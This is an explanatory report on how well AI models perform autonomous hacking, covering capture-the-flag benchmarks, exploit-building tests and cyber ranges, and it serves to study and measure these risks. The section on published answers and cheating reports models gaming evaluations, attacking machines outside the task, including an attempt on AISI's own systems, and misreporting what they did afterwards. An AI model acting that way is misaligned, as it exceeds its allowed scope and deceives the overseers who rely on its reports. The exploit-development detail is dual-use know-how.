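# How close AI is to breaking into hardened computer systems on its own: the measured record

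## What an intrusion consists of, and what "autonomous" and "hardened" mean

An intrusion is an entry into a computer system or network without the owner's permission. For decades, intruders used software for the repetitive parts and decided what to try next themselves. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now make many of those decisions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that the best models of 2024 could barely complete beginners' tasks. It found that Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. AISI could not tell from those tests whether the model could also get into well-defended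 networks.

To judge how close AI is to breaking into hardened systems on its own, we need to know which parts of an intrusion each test covers, how much the AI did without human help, and what protection the target had.

### The stages of an intrusion

Many security teams describe attacks in terms from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE sorts that behaviour into 15 "tactics", the goals an attacker may have during an attack. Six stages are enough for an introduction, and an attack on an invented company, Tidewell Freight, can illustrate them. Tidewell has 400 employees, an office network, and a database of customer contracts that an attacker wants to copy.

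The attacker begins with reconnaissance, finding out which of Tidewell's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who works at the company. Most of this happens outside Tidewell's network, where the company has little chance of noticing it.

Next comes initial access, the first foothold inside. Tidewell's drivers log in from the road through a server whose software has a flaw, and the company has not yet installed the fix. The attacker uses the flaw to run a program on that server. (A stolen password could have served just as well, with no software flaw at all.)

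The program has few rights on the server, so the attacker looks for a way to gain an administrator's powers, which is called privilege escalation. Those powers give access to more files and account details, but the contracts are on a different machine. Reaching them takes lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, attackers often have to pass through several systems and accounts to reach their objective, and those who log in with genuine credentials may be harder to spot than those who bring their own tools. At Tidewell, the attacker might go from the login server to a dispatcher's computer and then to the database.

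An intruder has to stay unnoticed at every stage, because every login, new program and large transfer leaves traces that a security team or its software may pick up. MITRE used to group the techniques for this under one tactic, "Defense Evasion". In April 2026 it split that tactic into two, according to its *Updates* (2026). One covers hiding among normal activity, and the other covers breaking the security tools so that defenders can no longer see or trust what is going on.

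Finally, the attacker copies the contracts out of the network. Another attacker's goal might be to destroy them, or to lock them and demand a ransom.

Real attacks do not keep to this order. O’Reilly's *The Adversary’s Modus Operandi*, a textbook chapter on ATT&CK, explains that the sequence changes with the target and with the attacker's skills and resources. Tidewell's intruder would probably go back to reconnaissance after every move, because from each new machine the intruder can see a part of the network that was not visible from the last one.

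The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert review, describes a contest that favors the attacker, who needs to find and exploit only one vulnerability, while the defender has to secure every system and entry point. That fits the first foothold well, but it fits the later stages less well if someone is monitoring the network. Tidewell's intruder then has to get through every stage without raising an alarm, while the company needs to detect the intruder at only one stage, as long as it does so in time. A test network without monitoring therefore leaves out much of what makes an intrusion difficult.

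### Finding a flaw and using it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is working code or input that uses the vulnerability to gain unauthorized access or control. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) against confusing vulnerability discovery with exploit development. Suppose a malformed message crashes Tidewell's login server. Vulnerability discovery is finding the mistake in the code that causes the crash, while exploit development is shaping the message precisely enough that the server runs the sender's commands instead of crashing. The attacker is usually aiming for arbitrary code execution, which is the ability to run any program they choose on the machine.

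A model can find a flaw and still fail to exploit it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's model found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart from one another, but could not build a working exploit from it. An attacker who wants to enter through a software flaw needs both skills. A defender can do a great deal with discovery alone, because the software's maker can repair a flaw that nobody has yet learned to exploit.

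How the work divides between finding a flaw and exploiting it depends on who already knows about the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists and the attacker has to find the flaw. An N-day is a vulnerability that is publicly known or already fixed, but still open on machines that have not been updated. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) points out that once a fix is out, an attacker can locate the mistake by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. This makes discovery much easier, and most of the work goes into the exploit.

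That work used to be slow, which gave defenders time. WannaCry, the malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. "Patched" is also a matter of degree, because even a target whose owners follow good practice can be open to attack for a week or two after a fix appears. The Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied were in the browser's public source code for a median of 19 days before the repaired version came out. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines, and forces a restart only on day 11.

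An exploit is only one part of an attack. Xiao and colleagues note that choosing targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection also take time and resources.

### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a command line, and run it in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. The loop continues until the model reaches the goal, stops trying or runs out of budget. Over a long attempt, the record grows longer than the model can take in at once, so testers add software that condenses the older parts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent for attacking a simulated company that combines a standard loop, common security tools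 and a way of compressing the history.

The instructions can be very short. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave the model a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess, repeating this until it reported either a bug or that it had found none. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting. They then assigned separate agents to different files, starting with the highest-rated. Another agent checked whether the reported bugs were important.

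This loop suits hacking because the agent can see immediately whether a command worked. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that longer attempts help most on tasks where an agent can check its own work, such as by testing an exploit, and help little where feedback is weak or absent.

Testers still have to stop an attempt somewhere. They usually set a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). Some cap the number of turns, the time or the money instead. The cap can affect the score substantially. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that when AISI raised its limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, models solved about 8% of the tasks for the first time. AISI's later work suggests that an agent needs roughly thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for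 an hour's task and billions for a week's. A low cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones most like an intrusion. AISI estimates that its simulated corporate attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

The caps have little to do with what an attacker could afford. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing becomes expensive because testers repeat many tasks many times.

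A budget can also be split across several separate attempts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, counts a scenario on its simulated networks as solved if any one of 16 attempts succeeds, according to Epoch AI's survey of tests. This is reasonable for a target that nobody is watching, since a failed attempt has almost no consequences for the attacker. At a company with a working alarm system, the first few failures might well end the attack.

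In most of these tests, the testers also switch off the safeguards. Companies release their models with training and filters meant to block dangerous requests. If these stayed on, a low score could mean either that the model couldn't do the task or that the safeguards had stopped it. AISI's *Incident Report*, on a July 2026 test, says that the developers' filters were disabled to measure the models' maximum capability, and that the public does not get the models in this form. Developers want the same measurement, partly because their formal risk thresholds refer to what a model can do. Scores from such tests therefore show what a model can do for someone who has got past the safeguards or never faced any, which is more than it would do for an ordinary customer.

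### Autonomy as a scale

At the lowest level of autonomy, a person asks questions and the model answers. Tidewell's attacker might ask it to explain an error message, but still types every command. At the next level, the person assigns a single task, such as building an exploit for a known flaw, and the agent completes it alone. At the third level, a supervised operation, agents carry out most stages while people approve the important moves. At the highest level, an autonomous intrusion, the AI system starts with a general goal, such as "copy Tidewell's contracts", and achieves it with no further human decisions.

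Mayoral-Vilches (2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars into a finer scale of six, from 0 (no tools) to 5 (full autonomy in all conditions). *Cybersecurity AI*, the paper that presents the scale, is mainly a criticism of marketing. XBOW, a company that sells AI for security testing, had called its product fully autonomous after it reached the top of a public ranking of flaw-finders, but XBOW's staff had reviewed the findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches argues that a system is not at level 5 if a person can veto its output at any point. By that standard, the best tools in June 2025 were at levels 3 and 4.

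This rule is sound for someone buying a security product, but it is stricter than a study of attacks needs, because such a study only has to establish whether the attack would have stalled without human help. A person who checks the results after a break-in has not helped it succeed. Level 5 also requires the system to repair the flaws it finds, which no intruder needs to do.

People can also help an agent before it starts. When AISI reported that Mythos Preview could attack networks autonomously, it added that testers had told the model to do so and had given it access to the network. If an agent starts inside Tidewell's office network and does everything else by itself, the test still doesn't show whether it could have got in.

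### Hardness as a scale

The easiest kind of target is a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained puzzle that the solver completes by retrieving a hidden string. Someone has planted the flaw, so the solver knows there is one to find. The hardest puzzles can defeat professionals, but AISI observes that even these puzzles test particular skills in isolation.

Attacking real software on a single test machine is closer to practice, but the difficulty depends heavily on the settings. Modern programs and operating systems have protections that make flaws harder to exploit, and Epoch AI's survey shows that testers differ on whether to leave them on. ExploitBench, a test built on the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, keeps the standard protections. ExploitGym, which draws partly on the same engine, turns them off, so scores on the two tests are not interchangeable.

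A cyber range is a simulated network in which a multi-step attack can run from start to finish. AISI's best-known range has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI acknowledges that when Mythos Preview attempted it in April 2026, the range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

Unlike those ranges, a hardened target has owners who patch it, configure it well and monitor it, and people or software that respond when something looks wrong. A hardened Tidewell would install the fix for its login server within days and prevent the drivers' accounts from opening the contracts. It would also have software on each computer that looks for suspicious behaviour and can cut the machine off from the network, and someone on duty overnight to respond to alarms.

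Live systems fall anywhere between the last two, because many real companies resemble the unhardened Tidewell. A break-in at a real company is stronger evidence about real conditions than a simulated one, but it is evidence about hardened targets only if the company was hardened. In defensive work too, a high benchmark score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities, according to the UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab*. Testing on a copy of a real system can narrow the gap between tests and practice. AISI had models spend two weeks looking for configuration mistakes in a staging version of its own research platform, though this is a smaller task than breaking in.

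The National Academies found no widely accepted framework for measuring what AI can do in this field, so the two scales rank evidence only roughly. Evidence that ranks high on both bears most directly on autonomous intrusion into hardened targets.

| Kind of evidence | How much the AI does alone | How hard the target is |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tests | A single task | Puzzle with a planted flaw |
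| Exploit-building tests | A single task, often with the flaw pointed out | Real software on a test machine, protections on or off |
| Simulated networks | Many stages, often from a starting point inside | Mostly vulnerable networks without active defenders |
| Trend estimates | Mainly single tasks | Mainly puzzles |
| Automated competitions | Finding flaws, and in some contests repairing them | Programs that nobody is defending during the contest |
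| Flaws found in real software | Discovery and sometimes an exploit; people often check the results | Real code, some of it heavily tested, outside a watched network |
| Breaches during testing | Many steps that no person chose | Live systems with varying protection |
| Attacks by criminals and states | Anything from advice to a largely automated operation | Live systems, whose protection is often unknown |
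| Expert judgement | The whole scale | Hardened targets, largely by inference from the other evidence |

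## Capture-the-flag tests

Most early measurements of AI hacking used capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. People have competed to solve these puzzles since 1993, when the hacking conference DEF CON held the first contest. Researchers adopted them because software can check the answers.

### How a task is built and scored

One of the easier tasks in *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) is called "1black0white". The solver gets a text file of seemingly random numbers and a message saying that the sender insists it is a QR code. In binary, the numbers form rows of ones and zeros, and the title hints that each one should be black and each zero white. A short program can draw the picture, and any QR reader can then turn it into text containing the flag. The solver submits the flag, and checking software compares it with the stored answer, which the model cannot see. The task is worth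 50 points, and the hardest in the collection are worth 500.

Solving that task does not give anyone access to a computer. CTF contests usually include about six kinds of puzzle, and many of the forensics and cryptography puzzles test analysis more than intrusion. Web and exploitation tasks are closer to a break-in, because the testers run a small, flawed server and the agent has to exploit the flaw to retrieve the flag. In one task from *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the agent receives a copy of a login page's source code containing a dummy flag and has to get the real one from the running server.

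A task is normally scored as solved or unsolved, with no partial credit. Testers repeat tasks because the same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next, and they report the results as pass@1 or pass@k. Pass@1 is the chance of success in a single attempt, often estimated by averaging over several. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent solves a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with a 20% chance per attempt has an 89% chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts.

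The gain over a whole test is usually smaller than this formula suggests. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 85 beginners' tasks. It solved 30% with one attempt at each task and 50% with ten. If its chance of success had been 30% on every task, it would have solved about 97% with ten attempts. Evidently the model could solve some tasks quite reliably and others hardly ever.

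### From school puzzles to a perfect score

The beginners' tasks came from InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks that *InterCode* (2023) took from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, solved 40 of them. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81. A more elaborate agent solved 72 of 100 that September, and in December Turtayev and colleagues reached 81 of 85, or 95%, with up to five attempts per task.

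Better models explain only part of this rise. Turtayev and colleagues had their agent write down its reasoning before each command and make a plan partway through. They also allowed it 30 turns instead of 10 and installed the tools it kept trying to use. Using only GPT-4o, the improved agent solved 79 of the 85 tasks within five attempts. The same model had solved only 43 in the original set-up, even with ten attempts. The low scores of 2023 and early 2024 therefore reflected the testers' software as much as the models.

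NYU CTF Bench is harder. Its 200 tasks are roughly university level and come from an annual contest that New York University runs. Shao and colleagues gave five models five attempts at each task, and no model solved more than 12.5% of the tasks in any category. The two open-weight models solved none. However, Claude 3, an Anthropic model, scored 1,500 points on the tasks from the 2022 final, more than the median human team's 1,321. Tasks were worth up to 500 points each, so solving three hard ones would have been enough to reach that score. Claude 3 scored nothing on the tasks from 2023. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the 2023 contest took place after the model's training data ended, so its 2022 score may partly reflect memorized solutions.

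Cybench is harder still, with 40 tasks from four recent competitions for professionals. Zhang and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by how long the first team to solve it had taken in the original contest, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Of the eight models they tested in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 17.5% of the tasks in single attempts. Four models solved a task that had taken the first human team 11 minutes, but without hints, none solved one that had taken longer.

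The human times come from the fastest team in a field of practised competitors, and most people would need far longer. The agents had only 15 turns per task, could see only their last three steps, and could take in just 6,000 tokens at a time. AISI now allows between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per attempt.

Twenty months later, Cybench was saturated, the testers' term for a benchmark that can no longer distinguish the best models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 Cybench tasks it was given in each of ten attempts, for a pass@1 of 100%. The company left out the other five tasks because of limits in its own infrastructure. It concluded that Cybench is no longer informative enough about what frontier models can do.

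Published Cybench scores are not always comparable. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a version with 39 tasks that allows three submissions per attempt and averages three runs. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives pass@10 on all 40 tasks. Anthropic has revised some of its older figures after finding that its grader had marked correct answers as wrong. We would not read much into a gap of a few points between two reports, but the rise from 17.5% to 100% is much too large for these differences to explain.

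### AISI's tasks by level of experience

AISI has its own suite, which had 96 tasks by mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four tiers of task, based on the experience a person would need. The lowest tier suits a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks require one to three years of security experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

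According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. A chart in AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Mythos Preview shows the best models above 85%. The software around the model affects results here too. Two weeks of work on one agent's tools and instructions raised its score by nearly ten percentage points, and the improved agent reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the tokens it had needed before.

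No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a few weeks after that, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The suite is too small for a three-point gap to show which of the top two is better. Two companies reached this level within weeks of each other, which makes it less likely that the result comes from a peculiarity of one model's training. The harder tasks include reverse engineering and exploit development. AISI built them with the security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

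This suite is also becoming too easy for the strongest models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, puts the suite's longest task at 12 hours of an expert's time. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, under a low cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt under that cap, and the sixth after AISI removed it. AISI uses these task lengths to estimate how fast models are improving, but without the cap the models succeed too often for the calculation to work.

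Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the leading closed models. On AISI's tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and the comparable Claude model both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the Claude model cost $12.50. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading closed models from the United States.

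### Contests between AI and human teams

Live contests compare AI models directly with people, and they use new puzzles, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov entered AI agents in two contests on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers (*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, 2025). The first had 403 teams and 20 tasks. Four of the seven agents solved 19 tasks, and the best came 20th, in the top 5%.

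That ranking makes the agents look somewhat better than they were. More than half of the registered teams solved nothing, and among those that solved at least one task, the best agent was in the top 13%. The organizers also chose only cryptography and reverse-engineering tasks that an agent could do on its own machine. The second contest, a week later, had over 8,000 teams and a broader set of tasks, about two thirds of which involved another machine. The best agent solved 20 of 62 tasks and placed in the top 10% of all teams, or the top 21% of those that solved at least one. Palisade Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, entered three agents that were not designed to interact with other machines, and they solved between two and five tasks.

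Anthropic entered Claude in a beginners' contest the same month, picoCTF 2025. Claude solved 32 of 41 tasks and finished 297th of 10,460 teams.

The largest comparison took place in November 2025, when Hack The Box gave the same 36 tasks to human teams and to teams using AI agents. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* counts 958 human teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one task. The AI teams solved tasks at 3.2 times the human rate across the whole field, and at 1.69 times the human rate among the top 5% of teams. Only one team, a human one, solved all 36 tasks, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, and the best AI team solved 32. But the leading AI teams were three to four times faster than the leading human teams. People supervised the agents throughout, so the contest measured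 what people and agents can do together.

Human supervision does not always improve an AI model's performance. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports on a live contest in which many participants worked with an AI model and often held it back with vague instructions and missing context. Agents that chose their own next steps outperformed most of the human teams and came second overall.

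In 2026 it became hard to find human-only teams to compare AI with. At Hack The Box's main 2026 event, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents. Fifteen teams solved every task, up from three in 2025, although the organizers had also changed the tasks. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a winning team that ran several models on each task at once, with another model passing useful discoveries between them. The organizers of EPFL's 2026 Lake CTF final in Switzerland banned language models.

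In April 2026, Include Security wrote that AI could not solve most tasks at DEF CON or hxp, two of the hardest contests, without human help. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that same month, so this judgement reflects weaker models, and several stronger ones have followed.

### Hacking without hacking skills

A high score by an expert's agent does not show whether a person with no expertise could get the same result. The research organization RAND tested this in 2025 by giving people CTF tasks, up to eight hours, and the chatbots available that August. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost everyone failed the harder tasks, including participants with some security background.

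In 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues tried the same tasks again with Claude Code, an agent that runs commands on the user's computer. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), they report that it solved each task in under an hour and that all the tasks together cost less than $20. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the only human help was minimal oversight to get around frozen processes.

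In the second round, the researchers operated the agent themselves, so it was not another study of novices. It also replaced 2025's models with newer ones and chatbots with an agent, so we cannot tell how much each change contributed. In one case a model saved time and money by building on what a different model had left on the target, which probably made the task look a little cheaper than it was. Still, the people in the first round mostly failed despite having every chance to follow a chatbot's advice, whereas the agent did not need a person to carry the advice out.

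Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. This seems right for systems as passive as a CTF server.

### Published answers, cheating and planted flaws

Leaked answers are the most obvious reason to distrust a CTF score. Contestants publish their solutions, and models train on large parts of the internet. Turtayev and colleagues noticed an agent submitting flags that belonged to other tasks. They then asked an agent to submit flags without solving any tasks, and it got nine right, seven of them almost immediately. They suspected that the model had seen part of the test in training but could not prove it. Cybench is vulnerable to the same problem because its tasks date from 2022 to 2024 and its creators published them with working solutions. Memorized solutions may have helped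 Mythos Preview get its perfect score, but they cannot explain why agents also did well in live contests, where the puzzles were new.

Models can also look for the answer during the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It defines cheating as any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least sometimes without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, since AISI's automated monitor probably misses some cases.

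Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others probed the testing software for the answer, or attacked machines that were not the target, including the one they were running on. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably report what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time.

AISI reviews the records of its tests before publishing a score, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its results. That makes its figures more trustworthy than those of testers who report no such review. One cheating attempt is also relevant to hardened targets. After AISI accidentally set a task that was impossible to solve, the model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, though AISI says it could have worked against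 a less secure system. This is a single case, but it shows a model attacking a well-protected target with no planted flaw, which CTF scores don't measure.

In an ordinary capture-the-flag puzzle, the solver knows that a way in exists because someone planted a flaw. Irregular's FrontierCyber test removes this help. It sets the model a security goal that software can verify, with no planted flaw and no intended route. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% to 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, "Elite". The difficulty labels are evidently a rough guide for AI, since GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Success rates on FrontierCyber are well below the same generation's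 results on ordinary puzzles, but they are rising quickly.

A real network has no flag to confirm success either. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes a trial in which ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, an agent system the researchers built for the purpose, found nine genuine vulnerabilities and beat nine of the ten professionals. Some of the existing agents did worse than most of the people. About 18% of ARTEMIS's reports were wrong. CTF tasks rule out this kind of error because the agent has either found the flag or it hasn't.

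CTF servers also have no one actively defending them. A few student competitions do have live attackers and defenders, and Anthropic has entered its models as defenders. In 2026, up to 32 of its agents guarded a network with little human help and finished seventh of 11 teams, behind several teams of eight college students, according to *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (The New York Times, 2026). The two people attacking that network also used AI agents, but gave them narrow tasks and watched closely for serious mistakes.

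## Tests of building working exploits

Because the best models now solve most capture-the-flag puzzles, testers have moved on to accidental flaws in widely used software. Most of these tests use flaws that have already been fixed. The testers give a model the last version of the program before the fix and ask it to trigger the flaw or build an exploit. The fixed version serves as a control, because a solution that uses the right flaw works on the old version and fails on the fixed one.

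The early tests also soon became too easy. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that no public test of exploit-building was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. Epoch AI found that on many of the tests people first used to compare it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, models were already scoring near the maximum, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at building exploits. Two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, came out in May.

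### From a crash to control

Most of the flaws in these tests involve memory, where a running program keeps its data and instructions. Triggering such a flaw makes the program read or write memory it should not, and the program usually crashes. A crash proves that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it. It may also take a service down for a while, but it does not give the attacker access to the system.

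To get further, the attacker needs controlled memory access, which means choosing what the program reads or overwrites. Modern software has several protections against this. Some programs load their parts at random positions each time they start, so an attacker can't know in advance where anything is. Some also have a sandbox, which keeps damage in one part of the program from spreading to the rest. An attacker who gets past these protections can try to achieve arbitrary code execution, which means redirecting the program to instructions the attacker chooses.

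*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the path to a working exploit into 16 steps in five tiers: reaching the flawed code, triggering the flaw, controlling memory inside the sandbox, controlling memory outside it, and taking over the program. Lee and Brumley argue that most earlier tests gave a single pass or fail for the whole path, and often counted a crash as a pass. A test that counts a crash as a pass cannot distinguish a model that can only crash a program from one that can take it over.

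### CVE-Bench and CyberGym

CVE-Bench consists of 40 tasks based on published flaws in web applications. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) According to Lee and Brumley, the best agents could exploit up to 13% of them, or about five. The tasks require an exploit, but breaking into a web application is different from breaking into a browser or an operating system with modern memory protections.

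The much larger *CyberGym* (2025) collects 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. In the main version, the model receives a description of a flaw and the unrepaired source code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Other versions make the task easier by adding the fix, or harder by leaving the model to look for flaws in the code on its own.

In early February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on CyberGym had doubled in four months. By September, it had dropped the test from its reports because scores were saturated. The best models can now reliably reproduce a flaw that someone has described to them. This helps defenders confirm bug reports, but most solutions only crash the program.

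### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench from 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript on web pages. V8 is also used in Microsoft's Edge and in many servers and desktop programs. Because it constantly runs code written by strangers, Google has given it strong protections. For each of these flaws, Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits an exploit that works against the version in use.

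The model receives V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix, but no input that triggers the flaw. It has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action. All of V8's standard protections are on, including its internal sandbox. The grading software sets a fresh random challenge for most of the higher steps, so the model can't pass those steps by printing an answer it worked out or saw earlier.

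In May 2026, the publicly available models could nearly always reach the flawed code and often caused a crash, but they rarely escaped V8's sandbox. Cheng and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution on two of the 41 flaws, and only with OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, did so on 18 in the standard set-up, and on 21 counting extra runs in which the testing software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. Anthropic ran its own models on this test, but Lee and Brumley checked the results and the records of the attempts.

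One of those exploits is hard to explain by memorization, because Mythos Preview used a plan that nobody had published. Lee had privately discussed that plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview's exploit also worked almost every time, while the known public exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. Reliability is valuable to an attacker, who may get only one attempt before the target's owners notice.

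Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Mythos 5.1 and published the results in September 2026, in the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 built full exploits in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. This is a share of runs, while Mythos Preview's 21 of 41 is a share of flaws, so the two results are not directly comparable. The average number of steps completed is a better comparison. In the standard set-up, Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 of the 16 steps, according to The Decoder, and Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80.

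These figures come from a model with its safeguards off. Fable 5.1 is the same model with filters that redirect any request flagged as a possible attack to an older, weaker model. On Anthropic's hacking tests, the filters flagged requests so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed about as well as the older model would have.

The same month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, three and a half months after the test came out. OpenAI was wary of this result because the model might have seen material about the flaws in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, puts the model's score on these at 39.0%. Some of the drop may come from harder flaws or a different way of scoring, but it is large enough that the 100% is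 a poor guide to how Astra would do on a newly public flaw. The 39% is a better guide, and it is still well above the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score. During this test, Astra also found and used two zero-days in V8 that it had not been given.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software. It contains 898 past flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the kernel, or core, of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Anthropic's system card uses a version with 869 flaws. The academic researchers designed the test, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and helped run some of the experiments.

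The model starts further along than on ExploitBench because it receives an input that already triggers the flaw. By default, it does not see the fix. It has two hours to run unauthorized code and retrieve a secret it has no permitted way to reach. Another AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the model used the intended flaw.

| Model | Exploits using the intended flaw, of 898 | In ordinary programs | In V8 | In the Linux kernel |
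|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower than the older Opus 4.6, but it stopped after an average of 14 minutes, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Its low score may reflect stopping early more than a lack of ability. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, including the tasks it failed.

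The main results come from runs with the optional protections off. When Wang and colleagues turned them on, success rates fell substantially but not to zero. The scores in the table therefore overstate what these models could have done to well-configured software in May 2026. Scores have risen since then. GPT-6 Astra reached 42.4%, according to noze, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 both with two hours per task and with six.

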